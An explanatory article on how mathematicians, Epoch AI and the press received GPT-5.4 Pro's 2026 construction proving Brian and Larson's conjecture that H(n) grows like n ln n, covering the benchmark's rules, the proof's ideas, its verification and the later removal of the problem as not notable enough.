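# How mathematicians and the press received GPT-5.4 Pro's solution of a Ramsey-style hypergraph problem

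## The problem, the benchmark and the announcement of March 2026

In March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro, a language model made by OpenAI, solved an open problem in combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements such as networks and families of sets. The problem is to determine how large a certain kind of set family can grow before a particular pattern must appear in it. Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate, and Liam Price, an amateur, gave the model the problem. Will Brian, an associate professor at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte who had worked on the problem for years, confirmed the solution.

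Brian had contributed the problem to FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved mathematics problems that the research nonprofit Epoch AI assembled to test AI systems. Epoch AI announced the result as the first AI solution on that benchmark, which is largely why newspapers covered a specialised result.

### The benchmark and its rules

Epoch AI already ran a benchmark called FrontierMath Tiers 1–4, made of very hard problems whose answers their authors know. Models were getting good at it, with GPT-5.4 Pro solving 50% of Tiers 1–3 and 38% of Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. But people had already solved these problems. AI systems had also begun to solve open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though it was difficult to tell whether those questions mattered or how hard people had tried to answer them.

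Epoch AI designed the new benchmark to settle both points in advance. In its launch post, *FrontierMath*, it restricted the collection to problems from research mathematics that professionals "have tried and failed to solve". According to a call for contributions on the website of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, Epoch AI wanted at least two professional mathematicians to have attempted each problem. A solution also had to be likely to exist and be worth publishing in at least a standard specialty journal. Each problem's contributor rated the value of a solution as "moderately interesting", "solid result", "major advance" or "breakthrough". Brian chose the lowest rating.

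The remaining condition is that a computer program, which Epoch AI calls a verifier, must be able to check a proposed solution on an ordinary laptop, so that nobody has to read a long AI-written proof for every attempt. This works well when the problem asks for one concrete object, such as a polynomial with a stated property, but less well when it asks for a construction for every whole number n. In that case the verifier runs the submitted algorithm on a few values of n for which no construction is known and a blind search would take too long. Passing is strong evidence of a general solution but doesn't prove it, so Brian's own confirmation provided assurance that the verifier could not. Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers to help pay for the benchmark. On the benchmark's main page, *FrontierMath*, it names OpenAI as the only buyer so far and says that it developed the open problems independently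 and is their sole owner.

Epoch AI retires solved problems because a later model could look up the published solutions. The benchmark can record whether AI has yet solved an open problem of a given importance, but it gives no percentage score for comparing models.

At the launch Epoch AI also listed the circumstances in which it would discount an AI solution, to avoid changing its criteria afterwards. It would do so if people had supplied the conceptual part, or if most of the solution came from an existing result unknown to those who had tried the problem. It would also do so if an AI company had used a supercomputer to run a search, or if a verifier had accepted something that fell short of what the contributor wanted. A more general concern was that AI might be unusually good at problems whose solutions a program can check. The first two circumstances are directly relevant to the hypergraph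 result. For most of 2026 Epoch AI marked a problem as solved by AI only if the AI had worked autonomously; in September it added a "human + AI" label for mixed cases. The hypergraph problem has the plain AI label.

### From the launch to the announcement

The pilot version, with 14 problems, was out by 29 January 2026, when the podcast episode *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* (Epoch After Hours, 2026), with the mathematician Daniel Litt, discussed it as new. In Epoch AI's first trials, staff typed the problems into the web apps of GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The models mostly solved the easier warm-up variants but did badly on the open problems, where they tended to try numerical optimisation when an idea was needed, or to identify the problem as open and stop.

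On 5 March Epoch AI removed one problem from the collection after deciding that no solution to it would be publishable in its own right. That problem already had an AI-generated solution, so "first AI solution" means only the first to a problem that Epoch AI still counted in March.

Epoch AI first ran GPT-5.4 Pro on the open problems before the model's release and reported that it solved none of them. The model made some new observations on one problem, but the problem's author had foreseen observations of that kind and thought them rather uninteresting.

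Barreto and Price then got a solution from the same model. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, they had started giving randomly chosen Erdős problems to the free version of ChatGPT in late 2025, which set off a wave of similar attempts. An AI researcher afterwards gave each of them a subscription to the Pro version. The magazine describes Price as a 23-year-old without advanced training in mathematics and Barreto as a second-year student at the University of Cambridge. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that Barreto later said he would soon join OpenAI's AI for Science team.

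Geby Jaff also got a solution by prompting a model, shortly after Barreto and Price did. Brian checked and confirmed Barreto and Price's solution. Epoch AI then announced the result in *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, crediting the two as first and congratulating Jaff. It also published the full transcript of the conversation with GPT-5.4 Pro and the model's final write-up. Brian said he would write the solution up for a journal and that Barreto and Price could join as co-authors. By the time of the announcement, Epoch AI had also got solutions from three other models.

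### Hypergraphs, partitions and H(n)

A hypergraph is a set of points, called vertices, together with a collection of subsets of them, called edges. An edge can contain any number of vertices, whereas in an ordinary graph each edge joins two. A vertex is isolated if no edge contains it.

A hypergraph contains a partition of size n if some of its edges can be chosen so that n vertices each lie in exactly one chosen edge. H(n) is the largest number of vertices a hypergraph can have with no isolated vertex and no partition larger than n.

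The smallest useful example has three vertices, a, b and c, and two edges, {a,b} and {b,c}. Choosing only {a,b} gives a partition of size 2, because a and b each lie in exactly one chosen edge. Choosing only {b,c} gives b and c, also a partition of size 2. Choosing both edges leaves only a and c, because b lies in two chosen edges. No choice gives a partition larger than 2, so H(2) is at least 3.

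H(2) is also at most 3. Brian and the set theorist Paul B. Larson introduced H(n) in a 2019 preprint, *Choosing between incompatible ideals*, and proved that H(n) is never more than n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which equals 3 when n = 2. Their argument is a kind of averaging. They consider every way of discarding some of the edges, note that at most n vertices can lie in exactly one of the remaining edges, and add up the resulting inequalities with weights from Pascal's triangle.

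For the other direction they needed to construct hypergraphs, which they did by halving n. To make one for n, they took a hypergraph that already works for ⌊n/2⌋ and another that works for ⌊(n+1)/2⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. They then added ⌊n/2⌋ new vertices and put them all into every edge on both sides. If the chosen edges come from both sides, each new vertex lies in at least two of them and doesn't count, and the two halves contribute at most ⌊n/2⌋ + ⌊(n+1)/2⌋ = n. If only one edge is chosen, the new vertices do count, but only one half contributes, so the total is again at most n. If several edges are chosen from one side, the new vertices don't count and only one half contributes, so the bound is lower still. For n = 2 this construction gives the three-vertex example above, with b as the new vertex.

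Counting the vertices gives the sequence that the AI had to beat:

k_n = k_⌊n/2⌋ + k_⌊(n+1)/2⌋ + ⌊n/2⌋, starting from k_1 = 1.

The sequence k_n begins 1, 3, 5, 8, 10, 13, 16, 20, so k_15 = 7 + k_7 + k_8 = 7 + 16 + 20 = 43. Similarly, k_10 = 5 + 10 + 10 = 25, so k_20 = 10 + 25 + 25 = 60.

| n | k_n (lower bound) | Upper bound, rounded down | H(n) in the 2019 preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
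| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 6 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| 15 | 43 | 49 | not determined |
| 20 | 60 | 71 | not determined |

The gap widens slowly. For large n, k_n behaves like ½ n log₂ n and the upper bound like n ln n, which is larger by a factor of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. Brian and Larson conjectured that the upper bound has the right leading term, which would mean that better hypergraphs exist. According to Epoch AI, they could not prove this in 2019 or in several later attempts.

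The row for n = 6 shows that k_n was already known not to be the best possible, because Brian and Larson had found two hypergraphs with 14 vertices by other means. Using 14 instead of 13 in the recursion raises the total by 2 at n = 12 and by 4 at n = 24. This gain is proportional to n, while k_n grows like n log n, so the gain as a share of the total approaches zero. Closing a gap of 1.39 therefore requires a construction that is better at every scale.

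"Ramsey-style" is a loose label for Brian's problem. Ramsey theory studies how sufficiently large structures must contain orderly pieces, and H(n) fits that description because any hypergraph with more than H(n) vertices, none of them isolated, must contain a partition larger than n. But Ramsey numbers concern colourings of the edges of a graph, and Brian's problem involves no colouring. The two are easy to confuse here because the pilot benchmark also included a problem about Ramsey numbers, for graphs made of triangles that share an edge.

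The question came from the study of infinite series. A conditionally convergent series has a finite sum only because its positive and negative terms cancel, and one can make it diverge to plus or minus infinity by keeping only some of its terms. Brian had shown that for any three such series, a single choice of positions to keep sends all three to infinity, while an example by Nazarov shows that four can be too many. Brian and Larson asked how many series are needed to guarantee that some n of them can be sent to infinity together. They translated this into a question about pairs of incompatible ideals (an ideal is a family of sets treated as small) and used hypergraphs to bound the answer to that question. Any H(n) + 1 conditionally convergent series include at least n + 1 that a single choice of positions sends to infinity.

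### What the task demanded

The benchmark had three versions of the problem, which an archived copy of Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* sets out.

The warm-up asked for one hypergraph with at least 64 vertices, at most 20 edges, no isolated vertex and no partition larger than 20. Constructions of that size were known, even though 64 is more than k_20. The single challenge differed only in asking for at least 66 vertices. No construction of that size was known, and Epoch AI thought finding one was probably too hard for brute force. The limit of 20 edges doesn't reduce the number of vertices a solution can have, because one can delete edges from any solution until each remaining edge has a vertex that no other edge contains. These private vertices form a partition, so there can be at most 20 of them. The limit also makes an answer easy to check, since 20 edges have only about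 a million subsets. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.2 Pro as having failed all three versions, including the warm-up.

GPT-5.4 Pro solved the full problem. The prompt, still available in the current version of Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, gave the definitions and the recursion and required a proof by construction that H(n) ≥ c·k_n for some constant c greater than 1. Small values of n could be exceptions, but the improvement had to be "in effect" by n = 15, where it means at least 44 vertices instead of the old recipe's 43. The answer had to be a Python function that accepts n and returns the hypergraph as a string such as {1,2,3},{2,4},{3,4,5},{1,5}. For n up to 100, the function had to finish within ten minutes on a typical laptop.

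So the task required less than a proof of Brian and Larson's conjecture. Any fixed gain would do, however slight, whereas the conjecture is that the full factor of 1.39 can be achieved. The model's argument established both. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, a later project to check the argument by computer, records a gain of 26/25 for every n from 15 on and a second bound that closes the gap entirely as n grows. But the same project gets only 65 vertices at n = 20, one short of the single challenge's target, which had looked like a stepping stone to the general problem.

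Brian called the solution exciting because of how it fits his and Larson's earlier work. Others thought the problem too minor to deserve the attention, and in July 2026 Epoch AI removed it from its benchmark as not notable enough. People also argued over credit, disputing whether the idea was new and how much of the work the people prompting the model had done.

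## What Will Brian and other mathematicians said about the solution

On Epoch AI's page for the problem, Brian called the result "an exciting solution to a problem I find very interesting." He said that the new construction removes an inefficiency from the lower bound he and Larson had proved, and that it in some sense mirrors the intricacy of their upper bound. The two bounds now match, which he considers quite good for a Ramsey-type problem, and he would like to understand why it works out so well. He had once wondered whether such an approach was possible.

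No other named mathematician seems to have assessed the result in public. Epoch AI quotes only Brian, and not Larson, who made the conjecture with him. We can infer little from this, since only about ten people knew the problem well and anyone else would have had to learn it before forming an opinion. Brian's write-up of the problem for Epoch AI, which predates the solution, names five other people who had taken an interest. They are Larson, two researchers who came to it from related questions about infinite series (Jörg Brendle and Tristan van der Vlugt), and two students (Jacob Page and Lauren Ostrea).

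The favourable view comes from one well-informed person who had a stake in the outcome, as co-author of the conjecture and prospective author of a paper on the solution. But his reasons are mathematical, so others can check them.

### What people expected beforehand

The write-up shows that Brian saw merit in the problem before it was solved. He reported a consensus that improving either bound would need "some kind of conceptual breakthrough". He and the others thought the lower bound was more likely to be improved, because its proof was much easier than the upper bound's and felt "somewhat coarse and inefficient".

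Page had made some progress in a 2021 master's thesis, with an intricate construction that beats k_n for most values of n. But his gain is only of order log n, which is negligible compared with k_n when n is large. In a 2022 undergraduate project, Ostrea wrote a program that established H(7) = 17. It had to run overnight to rule out 18.

Brian also estimated how long it would take to find a 45-vertex hypergraph for n = 15 by trying every candidate. On generous assumptions there are about 3.3 × 10^163 candidates, and a machine that checked 10^18 of them per second would need about 10^138 years. The final form of the AI construction gives 45 vertices at n = 15, because the bound H(n) ≥ (26/25)k_n equals 44.72 and the number of vertices must be whole. Brian's estimate rules out only blind enumeration. The hard part was finding the right structure. A search restricted to hypergraphs with that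 structure is vastly smaller, and GPT-5.4 Pro used one to find its best small examples.

### The inefficiency in the old construction

Brian didn't specify in his comment which inefficiency he meant, but one appears as soon as the old recursion runs twice. For n = 12, the recursion splits 12 into two halves of 6, and each half into two blocks of 3. Each of the four blocks, numbered 1 to 4, is a small hypergraph with no partition larger than 3.

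Blocks 1 and 2 share 3 extra vertices, meaning each one lies in every edge of both blocks. Blocks 3 and 4 share another 3, and all four blocks share another 6, for a total of 12 shared vertices.

For any choice of edges with at most one from each block, the number of vertices that lie in exactly one chosen edge must not exceed 12. Each chosen edge contributes up to 3 vertices from its own block, and a shared vertex counts if exactly one of its blocks has a chosen edge. The largest possible counts are as follows.

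| Blocks with one chosen edge | Old construction | New construction |
|---|---|---|
| Any one block | 12 | 12 |
| 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Any other two blocks | 12 | 12 |
| Any three blocks | 12 | 12 |
| All four blocks | 12 | 12 |

Half of the permitted total goes unused in the second row, because with one edge from block 1 and one from block 2, everything these blocks share is left out of the count and nothing replaces it. Brian and Larson built their hypergraphs as trees, with nodes as vertices and paths from the root to the tips as edges. In a tree of this shape, blocks 1 and 3 can't share a vertex unless blocks 2 and 4 have it too.

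In the transcript that Epoch AI published, GPT-5.4 Pro drops the tree and lets every group of two or more blocks share vertices. Each of the six pairs of blocks shares one vertex, each of the four triples shares one, and all four blocks together share three. This gives 13 shared vertices instead of 12, and the count is 12 for every row of the table. With one edge from block 1, for instance, 3 vertices come from the block itself, 3 from pairs, 3 from triples and 3 from the full group.

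If each block is the known five-vertex hypergraph for n = 3, the total is 4 × 5 + 13 = 33 vertices, one more than k_12 = 32. Brian and Larson's 14-vertex hypergraphs for n = 6 already gave more than 33 vertices at n = 12. But the new gain recurs every time the construction splits into four, so for large n the four-block construction improves on k_n by a factor approaching 13/12, about 1.083.

### Substituting hypergraphs into a frame

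*FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, by the company Math Inc, generalizes this idea. A frame consists of several blocks, each with a capacity, and a list of shared vertices, each assigned to a group of two or more blocks. At this stage, each block is a single edge, and its capacity is the number of vertices that belong to it alone. A frame is valid if, for any selection of edges, the number of vertices in exactly one selected edge is at most the sum of the capacities. The same must hold after discarding any of the blocks, along with every shared vertex whose group includes a discarded block.

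The construction then replaces each block with an actual hypergraph whose largest partition is no bigger than the block's capacity, and adds each shared vertex to every edge of the blocks in its group. The substitution theorem implies that the resulting hypergraph has no partition larger than n, the sum of the capacities.

The proof is short. In any selection of edges, if a block supplies two or more, every vertex it shares lies in at least two selected edges and so does not count. The block's own vertices contribute no more than its capacity, because the hypergraph inside it has no larger partition. After we discard all such blocks, each remaining block supplies at most one edge and therefore behaves like a single edge of the frame. The condition on frames then limits the contribution of these blocks to the sum of their capacities. The total is at most n.

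Brian and Larson's recursion is the two-block case. The theorem reduces the search for better hypergraphs of any size to a search for better frames, and a frame with a given number of blocks and given capacities is a finite object that one can check.

The prompt also required the improvement to hold from n = 15, which a frame designed for multiples of 12 doesn't ensure by itself. In its first answer, GPT-5.4 Pro added small frames for the other remainders on division by 12. It compared the resulting sizes with k_n for n from 15 to 59 and handled larger n by induction, since splitting a number of 60 or more into four nearly equal parts gives parts of at least 15. The worst case in that range was n = 32, where the construction has 114 vertices and k_32 is 112. The first answer therefore proved the bound with a constant of 57/56, and gave 44 vertices at n = 15.

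The constant in the Lean project is 26/25. The proof has the same outline, with a finite set of starting cases and an argument that carries the gain to all larger n. Either constant is enough to answer Epoch AI's question.

### How the new construction mirrors the upper bound

More blocks make for a better construction. Barreto and Price sent the model the 2019 paper, mentioned the conjecture and asked how far it could push the constant. It replied with a frame for any number of blocks t. If each block has capacity Q, every group of s blocks shares

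Q / C(t−1, s−1)

vertices, where C(t−1, s−1) is a binomial coefficient, an entry in row t−1 of Pascal's triangle. For four blocks of capacity 3 the row is 1, 3, 3, 1. This gives one vertex for each pair, one for each triple and three for the full group, so the 13 shared vertices were already an instance of the general rule. Math Inc's project calls these arrangements Lubell frames, presumably after David Lubell, who used similar weights in a well-known 1966 proof about families of sets.

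Brian and Larson's upper bound uses the same kind of weights. Each inequality in their averaging argument gives an upper bound of n on the number of vertices that lie in exactly one of the edges left after j edges are deleted. Its weight is 1/C(n−1, j), the reciprocal of an entry in row n−1 of Pascal's triangle.

An averaging argument of this kind loses nothing only if all the inequalities are equalities. In other words, every selection of edges would have to leave exactly n vertices in one selected edge. A Lubell frame has this property. Choose one edge from each of i blocks, with i at least 1. The number of vertices that lie in exactly one chosen edge is

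i × Q × [C(t−i, 0)/C(t−1, 0) + C(t−i, 1)/C(t−1, 1) + … + C(t−i, t−i)/C(t−1, t−i)].

The first term in the brackets accounts for the blocks' own vertices and the rest for shared ones. The sum in brackets equals t/i, so i cancels and the count is tQ, which is n, no matter which blocks one picks or how many. This supports Brian's remark that the approach "works out perfectly".

It also partly explains why the bounds meet. For each s from 1 to t, a Lubell frame has n/s vertices that belong to exactly s blocks, including the blocks' own vertices. If fractions of a vertex were possible, a frame with n blocks of capacity 1 would have n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) vertices, which is Brian and Larson's upper bound.

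Vertices come whole, however, and the formula then works only if n is a multiple of every number from 1 to t. For four blocks n must be a multiple of 12, for ten blocks a multiple of 2,520, and for twenty a multiple of 232,792,560. So t has to be far smaller than n, which leaves large blocks that need hypergraphs of their own. Substitution fills them, and for suitable n the result is

H(n) ≥ t × H(n/t) + n(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t).

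Each round of substitution adds n(1/2 + … + 1/t) vertices, and there are about ln n / ln t rounds before the blocks are too small to split. The total is therefore about n ln n times (1/2 + … + 1/t)/ln t, with an error at most proportional to n for any fixed t. When t is large, 1/2 + … + 1/t is close to ln t − 0.42, so the multiplier approaches 1.

The construction improves on k_n by a factor of 1.083 with four blocks, 1.161 with ten, 1.202 with twenty and 1.261 with a hundred. The factor approaches 2 ln 2, about 1.386, as the number of blocks grows. The Lean project states the result as a lower limit of at least 2 ln 2 for H(n)/k_n, meaning that the ratio eventually stays above any number less than 2 ln 2. Brian and Larson had proved that H(n) is less than n ln n + γn + 1/2, where γ is about 0.577. Together, the two results prove Brian and Larson's conjecture that H(n) divided by n ln n tends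 to 1.

Convergence to the limit is so slow that getting within one per cent of it with a fixed number of blocks takes more than 10^18 blocks. The theorem settles how H(n) grows, but it doesn't give a practical way to build large hypergraphs at sizes anyone would write down.

### Matching bounds in Ramsey theory

Exact answers are rare in Ramsey theory, which supports Brian's remark that the match is good by the field's standards. Nobody knows the classical Ramsey number R(3,10), the smallest number of people that guarantees a group contains either three mutual friends or ten mutual strangers. Mathematicians have determined fewer than 30 such numbers exactly, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians are closing in on the hidden order inside chaos*, and they usually settle for an upper and a lower bound.

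Those bounds can stay apart for a long time, even when the question is only how fast the number grows. For the group size that guarantees four mutual friends or t mutual strangers, an upper bound of roughly t³ dates from the 1930s. According to a Quanta Magazine article on a newer proof, the best lower bound until then dated from the 1970s. Another classical problem is to find how many points force a one-coloured triangle when every pair of points gets one of k colours. One of ten proofs that OpenAI published later in 2026 shows that the answer grows like k to the power of some constant times k, a substantial advance that still leaves the constant unknown. For H(n), by contrast, there is now a simple formula, n ln n, with the right constant in front.

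The comparison makes the solution look a little more impressive than it is, though. H(n) grows only slightly faster than n, and in 2019 Brian and Larson had already determined it to within a factor of about 1.39 without AI, which is close by the standards of Ramsey theory. The match is also only in the leading term. Brian's write-up gives exact values of H(n) only up to n = 7, and the new theorem adds none.

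The result is partly negative for the question about infinite series that led to H(n). H(n) is an upper bound on the number of series needed, and because it grows like n ln n, improving the leading term of that bound will require another method. Larger hypergraphs also don't automatically produce collections of series that are hard to send to infinity together, so the AI construction alone doesn't raise the lower bound for series, which was at best 2n − 5 in the 2021 published version of Brian and Larson's paper.

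The solution leaves room for further work, as Brian had expected. An archived Epoch AI page shows that, before the problem was solved, he rated it fairly likely that a solution would lead to more interesting mathematics, because he thought the problem was rich enough for most solutions to open new lines of research.

### The case n = 20

The benchmark's easier versions of the problem both concerned n = 20, and the numbers there look odd next to the general theorem.

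| Bound or target at n = 20 | Vertices |
|---|---|
| k_20, from Brian and Larson's recursion | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's first answer | 62 |
| Page's thesis, and the warm-up's target | 64 |
| Construction formalized in Lean | 65 |
| Single challenge's target | 66 |
| Brian and Larson's upper bound | 71 |

GPT-5.4 Pro solved the general problem, but its first recurrence falls short of the warm-up, giving only 62 vertices at n = 20, two fewer than Page found in 2021. The formalized construction has one more vertex than Page's.

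This isn't a contradiction, because success on the general problem was measured against k_n, not against the best hypergraph known for each n. At n = 20, improving on k_20 takes only 61 vertices. The difficulty was to improve on k_n by a fixed percentage for every n from 15 on, which Page's construction doesn't do. His bound at n = 15 is 43, the same as k_15, and his advantage as a share of k_n shrinks to zero as n grows. The new method's advantage increases with the number of blocks, so it works for the conjecture but helps little at n = 20, where twenty edges leave room for few blocks.

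Brian set the target at 66 because he wanted to exceed the known bound by more than one, to avoid an improvement that would seem trivial in hindsight. He also wanted a number far enough below 71 that such a hypergraph probably existed. A 65-vertex hypergraph is the kind of small step he meant to exclude. If the benchmark had contained only the single challenge, the formalized construction would have failed it, even though the method behind it proves the conjecture. H(20) may still be 66 or more. In the conversation, GPT-5.4 Pro described its hypergraphs for n from 15 to 25 as the best its search had found and did not claim they were the largest possible.

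### Who checked what

Epoch AI's program, Brian and Math Inc each checked something different.

The program tests the output of the submitted Python function for particular values of n. For small n, it is feasible to check every selection of edges, and GPT-5.4 Pro reported in the conversation that it had done this for n = 15, 17 and 21. With 100 edges there are about 10^30 selections, too many to check one by one. Epoch AI later obtained solutions from other models, but did not check whether those models could write a self-contained proof of the general result.

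Brian read GPT-5.4 Pro's solution as an expert and confirmed it. Epoch AI doesn't describe how he checked it, but his comment discusses the general bounds and how they compare with his own proofs, which he could not have learned from testing particular values of n. He could also judge whether the result was valuable.

Math Inc's formalization covers the logic of the lower bounds, including the substitution theorem, in about 6,300 lines of Lean. It appeared quickly. *FrontierMathOpenHypergraphs* (2026), the project's entry in the Lean package index Reservoir, lists a version from 13 March. The project leaves out Brian and Larson's upper bound, which went through peer review at the *European Journal of Combinatorics* between 2019 and 2021. The statement that H(n) grows like n ln n therefore relies on both the computer-checked lower bound and the refereed upper bound.

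### The planned paper

A journal article would add the view of independent referees. Epoch AI said the article Brian planned might also include further results prompted by the AI's ideas, and promised to link to such work from the problem's page. In late November 2026, eight months later, the page still had no link to a paper, and no preprint by Brian on the solution appears to be public. It is therefore unclear whether Barreto and Price have accepted the offer of co-authorship, or whether Larson will be an author.

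Eight months is not long in mathematics, and Brian and Larson's own paper took twenty months from submission to acceptance. For now, the fullest written accounts of the proof are the report GPT-5.4 Pro produced at the end of the conversation and the paper accompanying the Lean code.

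## The view that the problem was a minor one

The solution may be exciting, as Brian says, but the result could still matter little if the problem was minor. The best evidence that it was minor comes from Brian himself, who filled in a survey about the problem for Epoch AI before any AI had solved it.

### Brian's ratings

In answers that Epoch AI published, Brian estimated that about ten mathematicians were highly familiar with the problem. The table compares his other answers with the range across the 14 pilot problems, or with the minimum Epoch AI wanted from contributors where it had one.

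| Question | Brian's answer | Pilot range or minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians who had made a serious attempt | 5–10 | 2–4 to 50–100 |
| Time an expert would need | 1–3 months | 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years |
| Notability of a solution | moderately interesting | moderately interesting to breakthrough |
| Where a solution would appear | standard specialty journal | at least a standard specialty journal |
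| Chance of more interesting mathematics | fairly likely | at least somewhat likely |
| Chance that the problem is solvable as stated | 95–99% | at least 80% |

The problem was towards the easier and less-tried end of the pilot, and in its lowest category of importance. Its high figure for solvability also arguably made it less of a challenge. Part of the difficulty with many open problems is not knowing whether the thing being sought exists, but Brian was nearly certain that better hypergraphs did.

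For the time estimate, Epoch AI asked how long the mathematician best able to solve the problem would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of success. Few mathematicians can spend three months on one side question, so the five to ten attempts may have involved less work in total than Brian thought necessary.

But contributors warned Epoch AI that these guesses might be no better than noise. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one reader asked how anyone could know such things in advance. Another replied that it is easy to know who works on what in a specialised field, but that nobody can say with much confidence how long an open problem will take until someone has solved it. That seems right, so the small number of people is better evidence than the estimate of one to three months that the problem was minor.

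### A tool for another question

The mathematical background also gives some support to the view that the problem was minor. Brian and Larson introduced H(n) as a tool for their questions about ideals and series, because it was easier to handle. They claimed only that the hypergraph problem itself "may have some independent interest".

The hypergraph argument is also imprecise. It requires H(2) + 1 = 4 series to guarantee that a single choice of positions sends three series to infinity, but Brian had already proved that three are enough. Even an exact formula for H(n) would therefore leave the original question open.

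Brian and Larson already knew how fast H(n) grows up to a constant. A sceptic can fairly say that the AI determined that constant, for a quantity that began as an intermediate step in a paper about something else.

### Low-hanging fruit

Several readers on Hacker News argued that the problem had stayed open because it had received little attention. One, chromacity, compared it to an idea for a program that only five to ten people had ever toyed with, and said nobody would be surprised that the program didn't exist, "almost independent of complexity". Another, zozbot234, called the problem obscure and thought that a human mathematician could solve it with a few weeks' or months' work. A third, Yizahi, argued more generally that language models can now work through questions that people had given low priority because nobody needed the answers.

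The blog AI Beat reported that Hacker News commenters had said the problem might be "low-hanging fruit". One commenter used that phrase, but about undiscovered results in general.

There is good evidence that problems can stay open through neglect. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many Erdős problems never attracted much attention and proved easy once somebody made a modest effort. When Epoch AI asked Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who catalogues them, to choose unsolved ones that were both significant and difficult, he picked 68, about a tenth of the total. A problem that ten people know well could easily have been neglected.

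The mathematicians who knew of the hypergraph problem may also not have been the ones best suited to solve it. It is a question in finite combinatorics, but several of those who worked on it came from set theory or the study of infinite series. A specialist in extremal combinatorics, the study of how large structures can get under given restrictions, might have solved it quickly. This is a guess, however, and Brian and Larson did consult at least one other mathematician, Louis DeBiasio, whom they thanked for his thoughts on H(n).

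Other comments are less convincing. The commenter wrqvrwvq called results like this one "minor (trivial?)" and thought a few people with doctorates could have found it in a year if someone had paid them. That is several person-years, far more than Brian's own estimate. Another commenter, tovej, described constructing hypergraphs and proving lower bounds as common chores in mathematics. Such tasks are common, but Page's thesis shows that this one wasn't routine for the people who tried it.

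### Why a small problem can still count

The main reply to the low-hanging fruit argument is that the problem wasn't necessarily easy just because few people had tried it. Brian and Larson knew it better than anyone and had a reason to want it solved, but they had failed at it repeatedly. GPT-5.4 Pro also failed when Epoch AI first ran it, although one failed run is weak evidence about a model that may succeed only some of the time.

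On Hacker News, hodgehog11 objected that people had been researching the problem for some time and that calling it trivial belittled them. Another commenter, locknitpicker, went further, supposing that such a proof would be the crowning achievement of most careers in the field. That claim is hard to reconcile with Brian's choice of the lowest category.

qnleigh made the more useful point that Epoch AI had selected and published the problem before anyone solved it. When an AI company announces that its model has solved an obscure problem, the public can't tell how many other problems the model failed to solve, or whether anyone cared about this one beforehand. In this case, Brian had publicly stated his interest in the problem, and the limits of that interest, before it was solved.

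Brian had also thought it fairly likely that further mathematics would follow, and Epoch AI pointed out in March that his plans for a paper matched that forecast. But he made both the forecast and the plans, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

A great deal of ordinary research appears in specialty journals, including Brian and Larson's original paper, so anyone who dismisses the result as specialty-journal work would also have to dismiss much of what professional mathematicians publish.

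### The notability categories

In the pilot, Epoch AI hoped to fill its four categories evenly. When it relaunched the benchmark in July 2026, it defined them more precisely, mostly by who would care about a solution. The definitions in the table come from Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, and the examples are from its January launch.

| Category | Definition since July 2026 | Example from the pilot |
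|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least 10 years old, with work by at least two independent teams; connected to broader questions but not a priority for any large research programme | Graphs that raise a lower bound on certain Ramsey numbers |
| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy if their median output were of this calibre; little engagement outside the subfield | A family of algebraic surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points |
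| Major advance | The median person in an area as broad as number theory would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution | A degree-23 polynomial with a particular group of symmetries, the Mathieu group M23 |
| Breakthrough | The median mathematician in any area would want to know; a candidate for one of the year's best results | An algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number one, meaning that a single crossing change can undo it |

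On this scale, even a strong researcher would be content if a typical paper reached the second category. A lot of respectable work must then belong in the first category or below, which supports the reply about specialty journals.

The hypergraph problem met Epoch AI's entry conditions for the pilot, but it doesn't meet the new definition of "moderately interesting". Brian and Larson posed it in 2019, so it won't be ten years old until 2029. It is less clear whether two independent teams had worked on it, because much of the known work was by Brian and Larson and by students.

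### The removal of July 2026

On 31 July 2026 Epoch AI removed the problem from the benchmark. It said in a notice on the problem's page that the problem fell short of the minimum notability it wanted, "regardless of the content of the AI solution". In its changelog, it said it had made this judgement "in hindsight". It gave no more specific reason in either place. The age requirement alone would have been enough to exclude the problem, but Epoch AI hasn't said that this was the reason.

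Removal takes a problem out of the benchmark altogether, whereas retirement, which follows any solution, means that Epoch AI stops testing new models on the problem but still counts it as solved by AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the same day, gives the new total as 50 problems, three of them solved by AI. These figures presumably exclude the removed problem. Its old page is still up, labelled "Solved (AI)" and "Moderately interesting".

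Epoch AI removed two other problems that day, in their case because it had decided that its program couldn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One asked for a surface with many singularities, and the other was the unknotting problem, the pilot's example of a potential breakthrough. In September it dropped a fourth problem because it was no longer confident that a counterexample small enough to check existed.

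The relaunch had new aims, which may explain the higher bar. In January nobody knew whether AI could solve any problem of this kind, so a modest one was informative. By July, AI had already made "highly significant contributions to research mathematics", according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026). Epoch AI now wanted to measure how often AI succeeded on problems that mathematicians cared about, which required a fixed list of them. Including unimportant problems would distort the measurement, and including any that AI had already solved would inflate its success rate.

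Still, the timing of the downgrade is grounds for suspicion, since people may find a problem less impressive once a machine has solved it. At the launch, Epoch AI described the benchmark as "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness" of its problems. It also listed the grounds on which it might later discount a solution, and these did not include having misjudged a problem's importance. On the day it downgraded the hypergraph problem, it wrote in the Q&A for the relaunch that it rated doubtful cases low because it would be "disappointing to downgrade a problem's notability after it was solved". The problem it had removed in March also had an AI solution.

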